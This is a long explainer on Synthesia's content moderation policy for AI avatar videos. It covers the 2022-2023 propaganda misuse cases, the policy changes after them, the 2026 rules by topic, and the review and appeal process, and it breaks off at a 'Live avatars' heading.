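# Synthesia's content moderation policy and restricted content categories

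## What Synthesia makes, how it was misused and how its rules tightened

Synthesia is a British company, founded in 2017, that sells software for making videos with AI-generated presenters, which it calls avatars. A customer types a script and picks an avatar, and within minutes the software produces a video of a lifelike person reading the script aloud, without a camera or studio. Because customers could use the software to make a believable person appear to say almost anything, Synthesia checks every script before making the video and refuses those that break its content moderation policy.

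Under this policy, no customer may make prohibited content with any avatar. Only customers with a custom avatar (explained below) may make restricted content, and certain topics also require an Enterprise plan, Synthesia's contract for organisations. Farley's *Guide to Content Moderation*, the company's help-centre page on the subject, uses the same two labels. Synthesia revises its policy pages often, so any statement of the rules needs a date.

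### The product and its avatars

Most of Synthesia's customers are organisations. In a submission to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, the company said that more than 10,000 businesses used its platform, from small firms to members of the FTSE 100, usually for training, marketing and sales. By March 2023 its clients included the advertising group WPP and the National Health Service, which used the software for health information videos in several languages, according to The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023), a reprint from the Financial Times. The company has since grown considerably, and by January 2026 investors valued it at $4 billion.

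A stock avatar is a ready-made presenter that every customer can use. Synthesia generates some of these itself, but many are copies of paid actors. In February 2023 its website advertised avatars "based on video footage of real actors", VOA reported, and a month later the catalogue held 93 avatars, according to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023), an AFP story. A custom avatar belongs to one customer. It usually copies a real person who has consented on a recording, though since 2026 it can also be made from an AI-generated likeness. Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive, told a London audience that nobody can take a YouTube video and clone the person in it on Synthesia, Fortune (2024) reported.

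An actor who sits for a stock avatar consents once, and strangers then write scripts that the actor never sees, whereas an actor in an ordinary advert can read the script first and turn the job down. In practice, Synthesia decides which scripts the stock avatar's actor would have refused. The company told Ofcom that it limits the use of stock avatars to protect the actors from opinions and age-restricted products that they "might not want to associate with".

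### The rules in 2022

The Ofcom submission is the best record of Synthesia's policy before the misuse became public. It is undated, but Synthesia described its July 2022 terms of service as the most recent version, so the submission was written after that month. Responding to a call for evidence on online safety, the company set itself apart from social networks and wrote that it did not share the "Silicon Valley ethos" of a "public town square" where users can say anything.

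Synthesia checked all content internally before the customer received it, using automated tools to handle the volume and in-house moderators to judge context. The terms of service barred illegal content, adult entertainment, harm to minors, impersonation, and defamatory or discriminatory material. Customers also could not use stock avatars for content about religion, race, politics, gender or sexuality, for first-person experiences, or for regulated goods such as tobacco and gambling.

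Synthesia moderates content at the point of creation, checking it before the video exists, whereas a social network usually publishes first and removes later. Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, a case study that Synthesia itself submitted, describes this approach. The company held much the same position in July 2024, when Alexandru Voica, its head of corporate affairs and policy, told GZERO Media (2024) that Synthesia is "not a marketplace of ideas" and can therefore skip philosophical debates about harmful content. A firm that sells training videos loses little business by rejecting a political script, so strict moderation costs it less than it would cost a social network.

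In 2022, Synthesia did not yet have Know Your Customer checks, which a business uses to verify its clients' identities. It told Ofcom that it intended to add them.

### Three cases in one winter

The AI Incident Database's entry *Synthesia* lists three cases of political misuse, dated between December 2022 and February 2023. The database is a public catalogue that accepts outside reports, so three is a minimum.

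The earliest case involved Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese spam network that the US analysis company Graphika had been exposing since 2019. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published on 7 February 2023, describes two videos that its researchers noticed on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in late 2022. Both carried the logo of "Wolf News", an outlet that probably never existed. In one, a news presenter accused the US government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" about gun violence. The other stressed how much the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate.

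The researchers took the two presenters for hired actors until a reverse image search turned up the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, including an advert for freight brokers in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. Graphika traced the faces to Synthesia's website, where they were among the stock avatars as "Anna" and "Jason". Graphika had not seen a state-aligned operation use video of invented people before. The videos were poor propaganda. Their English was full of mistakes, and none of those Graphika identified passed 300 views.

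The New York Times reported the findings and interviewed Riparbelli. He accepted full responsibility for the lapse and said Synthesia had banned the subscribers behind Wolf News, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*, which relayed the interview that week.

By then a second case was already public. In January 2023 videos circulated on WhatsApp in which several avatars, posing as Americans, read the same script in support of the military government of Burkina Faso, whose leader had seized power in a coup the previous September. One began, "My name is Alisha and I'm a Pan-Africanist". A political commentator posted one of the clips on Facebook on 23 January, and another spread on Twitter after a specialist at the US Congressional Research Service shared it. Vice reported in *Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military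 Coup* (2023) that it could not establish who had made them. Some Twitter users blamed the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, without evidence. Synthesia told Vice that it had banned the user but would not name them.

Vice also found that one of the avatars from the Burkina Faso clips appears in a promotional video on Synthesia's YouTube account, where it tells viewers that the company's moderators make it "impossible to spread misinformation".

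The Venezuelan videos spread much further. A channel called House of News en Español appeared on several platforms in February 2023, presenting reports in English with Spanish subtitles. Its presenters were the stock avatars Noah and Daren, joined in at least one report by a third, Emma. Noah praised a tourism boom over carnival and suggested that talk of widespread poverty was exaggerated. Daren spoke about the money a baseball tournament had brought in, but AFP could find no official figures for it. Emma linked the opposition's former interim government to the alleged mismanagement of $152 million.

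Two of the videos ran as advertisements on YouTube, went viral on TikTok and then reached the state broadcaster VTV, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023). A well-known VTV host claimed that people were discussing the baseball figures in the United States and across Latin America. Misbar's *The dark side of AI propaganda in Venezuela* (2023) counted nearly 716,000 views, not including people who saw the clips on state television. That is far more than the 300 for Wolf News, but paid advertising can produce views from people who aren't interested, and Nisos' *AI-generated Venezuelan disinformation network* judged that the channel never gained significant influence.

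It is less clear who paid for the videos than some of the coverage implies. Misbar treats the channel as VTV's work, but the AI Incident Database lists the party behind it as unknown. President Nicolás Maduro joked about the suggestion that the government had made the videos, saying, "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence."

Synthesia told the Financial Times that it had banned the client as soon as one of its employees came across the video on Twitter. The ban therefore came between February, when the channel appeared, and 17 March, when The Irish Times carried the story. The company also reported the channel to YouTube, which removed its content.

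Dan Dewhirst, a British actor with a small part in Ridley Scott's *Prometheus*, signed with Synthesia in 2021, when the pandemic had left him with little other work. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?*, which draws on interviews he gave to Deadline and The Guardian, reports that the breadth of the contract worried him and he took it to his agent, his union and lawyers. Synthesia assured him that nobody would use his avatar for anything illegal or unsavoury. Two years later someone sent him a news report in which his avatar said that Venezuela was thriving. "I'm literally the face of fake news", he told Deadline.

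Dewhirst's complaint shows how much the actors behind stock avatars depend on the company's moderation. He had consented to the use of his face and had asked in advance about the risk that came true. Synthesia promised to screen the scripts, and when the screening failed he had no other protection. Synthesia told Deadline that moderation was an "ever-evolving challenge" and that it had since strengthened its protections. In March 2025 it set aside company shares worth about $1 million for the actors behind its avatars, which improves their pay but gives them no say over scripts.

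### Why a ban on politics had not stopped the videos

Synthesia's rules already prohibited political content when all of this happened. The limits on stock avatars that Synthesia described to Ofcom explicitly covered politics. Its website went further and stated that "political, sexual, personal, criminal and discriminatory content is not tolerated or approved", a line that Graphika quoted in its report. The failure was therefore mostly in enforcement, and it seems to have had several causes.

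Some of the scripts did not look political. Riparbelli told Vice that the Burkina Faso texts contained no explicit language and took "deep contextual understanding" to recognise. A few lines about crowded beaches at carnival could pass for tourism marketing, which is ordinary business for Synthesia. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) quotes his response when shown one of the Wolf News videos: "It's very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation". This defence has some merit, but it does not cover every case. A moderator can see that an attack on US gun policy is political without deciding whether it is true, and the same applies to Emma's report on the Venezuelan opposition. Even the Burkina Faso script explicitly asked its audience to support the country's authorities.

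The moderators also had little time for each video. Popular Science reported that the moderation team had four people, and the Financial Times reported that the company produced about 10,000 videos a month. If both figures are right, checking every video by hand would have required each moderator to review about 2,500 a month, or more than a hundred every working day. Software must have cleared most of them, and software of that period was far better at detecting obscenity or hate speech than subtle propaganda.

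Synthesia said on its website that it did not offer the software for public use and released videos only to "trusted clients". Yet Graphika found subscriptions from $30 a month, and the company was still planning the identity checks when it wrote to Ofcom. Synthesia said only after the Venezuelan case that it had made a user's earlier rejections visible to its moderators. Before that, someone could presumably reword a rejected script and resubmit it without moderators seeing the earlier rejection.

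Outsiders found the Chinese videos and drew attention to those about Burkina Faso, and an employee came across the Venezuelan one on Twitter. Every ban therefore came after publication. A ban prevents further videos but does not remove copies already on WhatsApp or state television. Synthesia's whole approach relies on checking content before a video is made, so a miss at that stage is hard to correct.

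### What changed in 2023 and 2024

Synthesia made its first changes within weeks. The Irish Times reported that by mid-March 2023 the company had banned all content in the style of a news report, introduced a digital watermark to identify videos as AI-generated, and tightened its review of each video. Laura Morelli, a spokeswoman, told AFP that the ban would apply to anyone "pretending to be a journalist".

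A moderator can apply the ban on news-like content on seeing a presenter deliver what looks like a news bulletin. Unlike the ban on politics, it does not require the moderator to know the state of the Venezuelan economy or notice that a script about baseball serves a government. Wolf News and House of News both depended on the bulletin format. María Virginia Marín of ProBox, a Venezuelan group that tracks misinformation, told the Financial Times that a supposed reporter speaking English, in what looks like international media, makes viewers doubt what they see around them. The Burkina Faso videos had no newsroom setting, though, and Synthesia still depended on someone recognising the politics in scripts like those.

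The 2022 limits on stock avatars were meant to protect the actors, while the new ban on news-like content is meant to protect the audience. The ban applies even when every statement in the script is correct.

Synthesia later relaxed its total ban on news content, which had also excluded real broadcasters. By July 2024 it accepted news content only from news organisations with an enterprise subscription, according to GZERO Media. The following month, Voica wrote in Synthesia's blog post *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) that the company had updated its policies in response to Graphika's findings and the New York Times report. The changes were meant to prevent political content with stock avatars and news-like content from accounts outside the Enterprise plan. Organisations that are not news media could not use stock avatars for media reporting, even if the report was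 accurate.

The update's ban on political content with stock avatars may not have been new, because Synthesia had told Ofcom in 2022 or soon after that such content was already prohibited. Elsewhere in the same post, Voica describes the ban as covering "opinion-type" political content, so the company may have changed the ban's scope or just restated it. Only the restriction on news-like content was clearly new after Graphika's report.

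According to Fortune, Riparbelli said in April 2024 that users had to verify their identity and give their consent before creating videos. An exception for Enterprise customers makes more sense with identity checks, because the company knows whom to hold accountable.

Synthesia also assigned more people to moderation. In August 2024, Voica said that 10% of the company's staff were assigned to trust and safety. That figure includes product and engineering staff, so it is not directly comparable with the four people who were watching for violations in February 2023.

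## How to tell whether a script is allowed

A customer has two sets of rules to check. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* is the contractual list of what customers may and may not do. The help centre explains how that list applies to each topic, with sample scripts for comparison. Synthesia published new help pages on many topics during 2026, and they do not always match the older pages or the contract.

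Four questions settle most cases:

1. Does Synthesia prohibit the content for everyone? If so, no other avatar or plan will help.
2. If not, can a stock avatar present it, or does it need a custom avatar?
3. If it needs a custom avatar, does it need an Enterprise plan too?
4. Does an Enterprise exception let a stock avatar present it after all?

As of 5 November 2026, the contract bans adult entertainment, exploitation of minors, threatening or discriminatory material, propaganda and conspiracy theories. Customers must also use the software for business, so a script for private use breaks the terms whatever its content.

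Whether most scripts that clear this stage are allowed depends on the choice of avatar. Farley's rule of thumb in *Why can't I use stock avatars for my content?* is that a script for a stock avatar should be neutral, factual and free of opinions and endorsements. References to real people, companies or current events can also rule out a stock avatar. A single word may change which avatar is acceptable. For example, Diaz-Gomes, in *Legal Advice and Information*, accepts "You can pursue legal action" from a stock avatar but calls for a custom avatar for "You should pursue legal action", because the second sentence gives advice.

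Paying customers can meet the custom avatar requirement fairly easily. Synthesia includes three Personal avatars in its Starter plan and five in its Creator plan, and usually has one ready within a working day. The Enterprise requirement is harder to meet, because Synthesia verifies the identity of the organisation or individual before letting them make political content.

Enterprise customers are exempt from some restrictions. For example, a lawyer's personal view of a court judgment needs a custom avatar on an ordinary plan, but an Enterprise customer can use a stock avatar for the same script. Diaz-Gomes adds that some Enterprise workspaces may have other exemptions and refers those customers to their contact at Synthesia, so the published pages may not list every exception.

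Adding a disclaimer does not change the moderation decision, and neither does removing the avatar and keeping only its voice, according to Synthesia's *Content Moderation FAQs*. Moderators review each edited version from scratch, even if the customer has changed only a couple of words. Giving the sensitive lines to a custom avatar does not help if a stock avatar's lines break the rules elsewhere in the video. Farley warns in *Guidelines for Using Stock and Personal Avatars in Videos* that one such breach can get the whole video rejected.

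### Five topics compared

The dates in the table are those on which each version of the rules was online.

| Topic | A stock avatar may present | Needs a custom avatar | Barred for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (5 December 2026) | Neutral accounts of past events; explanations of political ideas | Opinions, campaigns and upcoming elections, on an Enterprise plan only | Encouraging people to manipulate or undermine democratic processes |
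| News (27 November 2026) | Internal company updates; journalism training; sourced explainers | Satire and fictional news; current events, on an Enterprise plan only | Conspiracy theories, defamation and unverified claims |
| Religion (19 November 2026) | History, beliefs and festivals | Scripture, prayer, personal testimony and community appeals | Attacks on believers; promotion of harmful practices |
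| Sexual content (21 February 2026) | Harassment-prevention training; education about consent | Victims' testimony; non-sexual nudity in health, art or history | Pornography; any sexual content involving minors |
| Hate (19 June 2026) | Nothing listed | Respectful debate about discrimination; awareness and history | Incitement to violence or harm |

### Politics and news

Suppose a company wants a stock avatar to introduce three new hires. In January 2026 it would have needed an Enterprise plan, because Diaz-Gomes's *Disagreeable Content* allowed internal news with stock avatars only as an Enterprise exception. By late November, Diaz-Gomes's *Media Reporting (News)* listed internal company updates as suitable for stock avatars without mentioning a plan. The company should still leave out confidential information and details about third parties.

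Whether a script is allowed also depends on who appears to be speaking. A stock avatar can introduce a new colleague named Judy, but it cannot say "Hi, I'm Judy." Diaz-Gomes's *Impersonation* requires a custom avatar of Judy for that.

A report on this week's election needs both a custom avatar and an Enterprise plan, even if it is neutral, because it concerns current events as well as politics. Diaz-Gomes's *Political Content* includes a sample script that needs both despite containing no opinion: "State elections will be held on August 20th this year", followed by a reminder to enrol. Synthesia may want an identifiable customer behind such a script because a wrong date could cause people to miss the vote.

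A stock avatar can describe a past election as history. Diaz-Gomes doesn't say how long ago the election must have been, so a video about last month's vote might or might not be allowed.

Political opinions need the same combination of avatar and plan, but a customer can often reword them for a stock avatar. Diaz-Gomes suggests replacing a statement that a proposed law "was awful and clearly discriminatory" with one that it "was criticised as discriminatory". The new wording attributes the judgement to unnamed critics, so the actor doesn't appear to hold the view, but the audience hears much the same message. Someone with a political aim could write a whole script this way, and Synthesia would then have to rely on its rules on accuracy and propaganda to block it.

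The news rules are less strict for fiction than for reporting. A customer with a custom avatar can make a satirical bulletin on an ordinary plan if the characters are invented and no reasonable viewer would take it for real. The written rules on political satire have also loosened. The January rules limited it to the Enterprise plan, whereas the November page requires only a custom avatar.

The line between reporting and explaining is less clear. Diaz-Gomes lets a stock avatar cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, on how far temperatures have risen, but further down the same page requires a custom avatar and an Enterprise plan for a sentence citing the IPCC on the cause of climate change. Both sentences are sourced and match the scientific consensus, so a customer reading the page has no obvious way to predict that they would be treated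 differently.

*Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025) gives Synthesia's own example of a borderline script. A workplace-safety video tells staff, "There are news reports of a weather event affecting our warehouse", and asks them to travel carefully. Internal updates like this suit a stock avatar, but mentioning current events can rule one out. Voica wrote that even a harmless mention like this gets a careful review, which doesn't mean it will be refused. The notice should pass under the November 2026 rules because the company is informing its own staff, not reporting the weather to the public. A customer in a hurry could leave out the mention of news reports and tell staff that the weather near the warehouse is bad.

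### Religion

Synthesia has relaxed its 2022 ban on religious content with stock avatars. Farrugia's *Religious Practices* includes an overview of Diwali and its traditions as a sample script for a stock avatar, so scripts about the history of a religious festival are allowed on any plan.

A recited prayer needs a custom avatar but no Enterprise plan. Farrugia's page lists scripture readings and personal testimony, with a passage from the Gospel of John as a sample, and the January table also lists prayers and psalms. The same video about Diwali could describe when families pray and what the prayers mean without a custom avatar. If the presenter starts to pray, the actor appears to profess a faith, and the customer has to change the avatar but, as Farrugia points out, not the wording of the script.

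Community appeals, such as a congregation's invitation to volunteer at its food bank, also need a custom avatar. One of Farrugia's suggested rewordings seems to conflict with this, because it has a stock avatar speak of "our community" and the teachings that guide it, while Farley says stock avatars may not represent a particular organisation or viewpoint. A religious group would be safer using a custom avatar whenever the presenter speaks as a member.

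No avatar may condemn people for their beliefs or promote unlawful or harmful practices in the name of religion. The ban also covers recruiting for groups that control their members, for instance by discouraging contact with outsiders.

### Sexual content and hate

An employer can use a stock avatar for training on how to recognise and prevent sexual harassment. Taylor's *Safety* lists company HR material and resources for victims among the permitted uses. If the training includes a victim's own story, the employer needs a custom avatar and must leave out graphic detail. Education that involves non-sexual nudity, such as a lesson on breastfeeding, also needs a custom avatar.

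Synthesia bans pornography, even with a consenting custom avatar or an Enterprise plan. Taylor includes written and spoken descriptions of explicit scenes, so a script can break the rule without any sexual image. The ban also covers fictional people.

These rules are more likely than the others to be out of date. Taylor's page was online in February 2026, but Synthesia's index of policy articles, *Ensure Trust & Safety*, did not list it on 30 May. The contract also banned adult entertainment as of November. For the training, the closest recent guide is Farrugia's *Bullying and Cyberbullying*, which similarly assigns HR training to stock avatars and victims' stories to custom ones.

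Synthesia's *Harmful Behaviour* requires a custom avatar for respectful debate about discrimination, material that raises awareness of hate, and the history of segregation, with no Enterprise exception. An employer could therefore use a stock avatar for a module on bullying but need a custom avatar for one on racism.

The topic a moderator files the script under may matter as much as its tone. On the politics page, Diaz-Gomes allows a stock avatar to report that many LGBTQ+ people opposed a past bill and called it discriminatory. Under the hate rules, the same sentence could count as restricted history.

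Synthesia prohibits incitement with every avatar. This includes calling for, praising or wishing for violence against people because of a protected characteristic, even if the script only hints at it. A debater in a video may therefore argue about whether a law discriminates against a minority, but may not suggest that the minority deserves to suffer. Synthesia treats extremist groups similarly. A custom avatar can explain a terrorist organisation's history without violent depictions, but Synthesia bars praise and recruitment.

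### Money, medicine and age-restricted goods

These topics follow the same pattern but have more Enterprise exceptions. A stock avatar can explain how currency trading works or what ibuprofen is for. Market analysis and a clinic's account of how it treats diabetes need a custom avatar, and no customer may promise guaranteed returns or cures. Diaz-Gomes's *Investment Products and Services* lets Enterprise customers use stock avatars to teach risk management and fraud prevention. It requires other customers to use a custom avatar for both, but it also lists a module on the "common signs of investment fraud" as an example of content for stock avatars, without mentioning a plan. For content on treatments and diagnoses for corporate audiences, Diaz-Gomes's *Medical Advice and Information* tells customers to use an Enterprise workspace but doesn't name an avatar type. The January table allowed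 stock avatars for this content, except in testimonials by patients or professionals. The table also let Enterprise customers use stock avatars for internal training on age-restricted products, such as how to sell or package them, but Farley's page of November 2026 requires a Personal or Studio avatar and makes no exception. Advertising alcohol, tobacco, firearms or gambling breaks the contract on any plan.

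### Where the texts disagree

The most important conflict concerns news and politics. Under the contract, a customer may use a stock avatar in a news broadcast, a political campaign or commentary on current events if Synthesia consents in writing. The contract does not limit this consent to a particular plan. The help centre does not include this option, and according to Diaz-Gomes, all of these uses require an Enterprise plan and a custom avatar. Synthesia probably intends written consent as an individual exemption from a general rule, in which case the texts are compatible. A customer without written consent should assume that the help-centre rule applies.

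The contract is even looser on opinions. It forbids customers to make viewers think that the actor behind a stock avatar personally holds an opinion or has a medical condition, but allows this on Enterprise plans. Read literally, the clause lets an Enterprise customer make an actor appear to have an illness they don't have. Synthesia said it wanted to protect its actors from this kind of association, so the clause may be badly drafted.

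Synthesia's help centre gives inconsistent guidance on scripts that express opinions. *Platform Integrity*, online in April 2026, barred stock avatars from "any kind of statement of opinion". In December, Diaz-Gomes still told customers to avoid scripts that could pass for the actor's own views or experiences, with no exception for Enterprise customers. But the legal page does make an Enterprise exception for personal views about laws.

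The texts also differ on impersonation. The contract's impersonation clause prohibits only misleading impersonation, and only on plans other than Enterprise. Enterprise customers are still bound by other clauses that prohibit fraud and violations of a person's publicity rights. Diaz-Gomes rules out any avatar that claims to be a specific real person without disclosure, whatever the plan. Satire and tributes are possible with a custom avatar, as long as viewers do not take them for genuine or officially endorsed.

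The rules on internal training are also unclear. The contract exempts clearly labelled training and role-play if a reasonable viewer would understand that the scenario does not describe a real person. However, Synthesia says in its FAQs that internal use does not change a moderation decision. The label probably helps most with role-play. Diaz-Gomes accepts a stock avatar playing a patient in a training scenario that the script labels as fictional, but the same avatar may not say that it struggles with depression every day.

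The 2026 topic pages accept a "Personal/Studio/Synthetic Avatar" for restricted content, but it is unclear whether "synthetic" covers the "synthetic stock avatars" described in Synthesia's *Which avatar type is right for me?*. Those avatars are fully AI-generated and available on all plans. If they do count, any customer could have a stock avatar recite scripture, and no real actor would be associated with it. Farley's general guide still reserves restricted content for Studio and Personal avatars, so a customer should ask Synthesia before relying on a synthetic one.

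### What a careful customer should do

Where the contract and the moderation guidelines differ, it is safest to follow the stricter one. Synthesia states in its FAQs that it checks all content against the guidelines, so it may reject a video even if the customer has a good argument that a looser clause in the contract allows it. The customer can appeal, but that may take too long for a news report or an election notice.

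A customer who needs the looser rule should get Synthesia's agreement in writing before production begins. The request should include the script, the avatar, the plan and the intended audience, because a general assurance that "political content is fine" would not answer most of the questions above. Enterprise customers can send it to their Customer Success contact. Saving a dated copy of the relevant page also makes sense, because the rules on internal news changed a lot between January and November 2026.

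For a restricted topic, Farley recommends using custom avatars throughout the video. The customer also needs the consent of the person depicted, and should check that this consent covers the specific statements in the script. For example, a doctor who agreed to present a clinic's opening hours may not have agreed to recommend a treatment.

The customer should also decide where the video will appear. According to Farley's *Synthesia Video Licensing*, the licence permits ordinary social media posts with stock and synthetic avatars but excludes paid promotion, and it requires permission for television. A neutral product video can therefore pass moderation but break the licence if the customer pays a platform to promote it. With a custom avatar, whether paid promotion is allowed depends on the agreement with the person whose likeness the avatar uses.

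## What happens to a script between submission and release

Suppose a diabetes clinic on a Creator plan has a stock avatar say, "We start most of our patients on metformin." The line describes the clinic's own treatment, so it needs a custom avatar. The clinic may learn this before it submits the script. Farley's *How does Script Remediation Guidance work in Synthesia?* describes a tool that analyses the draft and shows a message in the editor about anything worth reviewing. Customers on the Basic, Starter and Creator plans always have it, while Enterprise administrators have to switch it on. Farley adds that a warning does not predict the moderation decision, and the clinic can submit the script anyway.

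### From the Generate button to a decision

Clicking Generate starts the automated check, which Farley describes as instant. The check uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and harmful. Synthesia trained them on its past decisions, according to Voica's *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (2026).

According to Farley's guide, flagged scripts go to a human moderator. But the software also rejects scripts by itself, and in 2025 it removed about twelve times as many items as the moderators did. It may therefore reject the clinic's script before anyone at Synthesia has read it.

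If the script does reach a moderator, its purpose matters more than any single word. In *Understanding Synthesia's Manual Review Process*, Diaz-Gomes lists the topic, the type of avatar and the intended use of the video among the things moderators consider, and advises customers to make an educational or training purpose clear. Doing so could settle whether a script about phishing emails is a scam or a security lesson. It would not help the clinic, because the problem there is the avatar.

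Moderators work around the clock, but Farley gives no deadline for manual review and only tells customers to contact support after 24 hours. Submitting the same video again makes the wait longer.

Synthesia emails the customer when an approved video is ready. If it rejects a video, it notifies the customer in the app and sends an email with a brief explanation. It gives no notice when it rejects a free demo video. The explanation is deliberately general because, as Farley writes in *How does Synthesia moderate content?*, withholding the full details helps to stop people working around the policies. The editor tool partly undermines this, because someone testing the limits can reword a draft until the warning disappears, without ever having a video rejected. Synthesia seems to accept that risk to help customers who make honest mistakes.

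Moderators apply the policies in force on the day they review a video, so an earlier approval does not guarantee a later one. A clinic that updates last year's video may have it rejected over a passage that passed the first time.

### Correction, appeal and ban

The clinic can switch to a custom avatar or reword the line. A stock avatar could probably say "Doctors often prescribe metformin for type 2 diabetes", for example. In *How do I resolve a rejected video?*, Farley recommends duplicating the rejected video, then editing and submitting the duplicate.

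Until recently, a customer whose video failed moderation could lose all of it, including earlier versions that broke no rule. On 1 April 2026, Voica called this "too blunt" in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0* and announced that rejected videos now stay editable. Synthesia had already told customers in its FAQs in March that they could edit a rejected video, so the change probably came some time before the announcement.

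A paying customer who thinks the decision was wrong can appeal through an online form. Synthesia reviews appeals within 48 hours and emails the result, which is final. According to Diaz-Gomes, it handles appeals separately from the original decision, though this may not mean a different person reviews the case. Extra context about the video's purpose can help. If only software has judged the script, the appeal may be the first time a human reads it. About 31% of appeals succeeded in 2025. If manual review takes one day and an appeal takes two, a customer with a fixed publication date needs to submit at least three days ahead to leave time for both.

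Farley explains in *What happens when I receive a final warning for a policy violation?* that each rejection notice serves as a warning. After several warnings, Synthesia issues a final one, and one more rejected script leads to a permanent account ban. Farley does not say how many rejections it takes, whether old ones expire, or whether colleagues in the same organisation share one count.

This makes trial and error risky. A customer given only a general reason may need several attempts to find the offending line, and each failed attempt is another rejection. After a final warning, appealing or asking support is safer than guessing again, because Synthesia takes no further action while an appeal is pending, although the warning stays active.

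Synthesia can skip these steps. Under the Acceptable Use Policy, it may suspend or terminate access if it believes a violation is deliberate or repeated, or creates a credible risk of harm. Synthesia's *Customer Terms of Service*, as of August 2026, normally give a customer in serious breach 30 days to fix the problem, but let the company end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes the customer is using the software illegally. A customer whose contract is terminated for cause still owes any unpaid fees for the rest of the subscription.

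### Looser filters and a second pass

In the April announcement, Voica also acknowledged that Synthesia had deliberately made its first automated filters strict, and that they had blocked some legitimate videos. The company now wants to reject fewer legitimate scripts without letting more harmful ones through. Loosening a filter normally lets more of both through, so the plan depends on more accurate software. Voica said outside vendors were helping with this.

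Two months later Synthesia named one of them, Cinder, which sells content moderation software. Synthesia had built its own moderation tools since 2017. Cinder's software now rechecks every decision the classifiers make. It gathers more context and passes a case to a person only if it needs human judgement. Each reviewer decision helps retrain the system.

The arrangement should spare moderators a lot of routine work, but it also means that software determines which cases they see. Customers can appeal when it wrongly rejects a script, but reviewers don't see the scripts it wrongly approves, and nobody has a reason to complain about those until the video is out. Synthesia looks for such mistakes through red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful scripts past the checks. Scripts as subtle as those about Burkina Faso would be a good test of the new system.

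Language coverage may be another weak point. The Next Web (2026) reported that Cinder's classifiers support more than 100 languages. Synthesia advertises videos in more than 160, so scripts in some smaller languages may depend on its other checks.

### From the 3Cs to the 3Rs

Synthesia's founders called their approach the 3Cs, for consent, control and collaboration. In practice, Synthesia cloned people only with their permission, checked content before making the video, and worked with regulators and the rest of the industry. On 5 June 2026, the day after the Cinder announcement, Synthesia (2026) introduced the 3Rs, "Review, Report, and React", which it said build on the 3Cs without replacing them.

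"Review" means assessing risk before a product launches and throughout its use, so that Synthesia treats an internal training video differently from an attempt at impersonation. "Report" is about traceability. Synthesia wants to know who made a video, for which organisation, and who is responsible when an outside company supplies part of the technology. "React" means responding to new abuses and correcting rules that block legitimate work.

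The practical reason for the change is that Synthesia, which developed most of its AI in-house six years ago, now also uses other companies' image and video models. It accepts that those suppliers are responsible for some of the safeguards.

When a customer asks for a new background or outfit, the request goes to the supplier, whose own filter may refuse it. Farley writes in *Why was my AI generated asset blocked?* that Synthesia cannot override the refusal and may not be able to explain it. The appeals process doesn't help here, so the customer has to rephrase the request and try again. Words with an innocent meaning, including clinical terms, can trigger a refusal, which could be a nuisance for the diabetes clinic. Synthesia still moderates the finished video, so it may reject a scene that the supplier allowed.

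Consent is a harder problem for custom avatars with an AI-generated likeness. A customer who describes an invented face has nobody to ask for consent, but the face may resemble a real person, by accident or by design. Voica wrote that Synthesia increasingly depends on the suppliers' models, alongside its own controls, to block likenesses made without consent. Synthesia says that it does not want to "outsource accountability to vendors", but the safeguard's effectiveness depends on a filter that another company runs and can change.

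### Refusing a video that nobody has seen

The industry group Partnership on AI has published the most detailed outside discussion of checking scripts before rendering. In February 2023 it launched a voluntary framework for companies that make or distribute AI-generated media, which required supporters to submit case studies. Synthesia's was in the first batch, published in March 2024, according to Voica's *The Partnership on AI publishes Synthesia's case study* (2024). Partnership on AI's summary says Synthesia had to moderate at scale while handling difficult borderline cases.

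Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) analysed that case study and ten others for the group in *From Principles to Practices*. Synthesia divides content into the obviously harmful, the obviously harmless and a "gray zone", with examples from sexual health and cryptocurrency. Leibowicz and Cardona conclude that both toolmakers and social networks should moderate content, because if Synthesia refuses to make a misleading video about sexual health, no network has to catch it later. The events of 2023 support this, since Synthesia's bans came only after the videos were out.

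Leibowicz and Cardona also describe the objection that moderation by toolmakers stifles expression and gives a few institutions too much power. Their example is Cloudflare, an internet security company that stopped serving the forum 8chan in 2019 because extremists used it to share violent material. Even then, its chief executive openly questioned what role such a company should play in deciding what stays online. Unlike Cloudflare, which was judging a forum that people could already read, Synthesia judges a script before it has an audience and often has to guess what the video will be used for.

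Fisher (2024) focuses on social networks, arguing that they should improve and enforce their existing rules whether a person or a machine made the content. Generative AI makes the problem of harmful content much bigger, in Fisher's view, but calls for the same approach. Relying on platforms' rules would leave lawful speech alone until someone publishes it, but would offer less protection on a private messaging service, such as the one where the Burkina Faso videos first circulated.

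Synthesia's reply, which Voica gave to GZERO Media, is that it sells a business tool and does not run a forum. This is a reasonable answer for a single company, because a campaigner whose script Synthesia refuses can still film a person reading it or use another program. It would be weaker if every large provider adopted similar rules, which an industry framework makes more likely. It also does little for customers whose lawful business videos the early filters blocked by mistake.

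Checking scripts before release also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. When a social network removes a post, people who saw it can object, and journalists can ask why it disappeared. Only Synthesia and the customer know about a rejected script. Leibowicz and Cardona therefore want toolmakers to document and disclose their borderline decisions, and they doubt that voluntary commitments will be enough. Synthesia publishes its rules with sample scripts and releases yearly totals, but it has described only a few borderline cases, so an outsider cannot tell how consistently it decides them.

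Synthesia helped launch the framework and wrote its own case study, so the group's support for the company's approach is not an independent audit. Leibowicz and Cardona concede that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation.

### Live avatars

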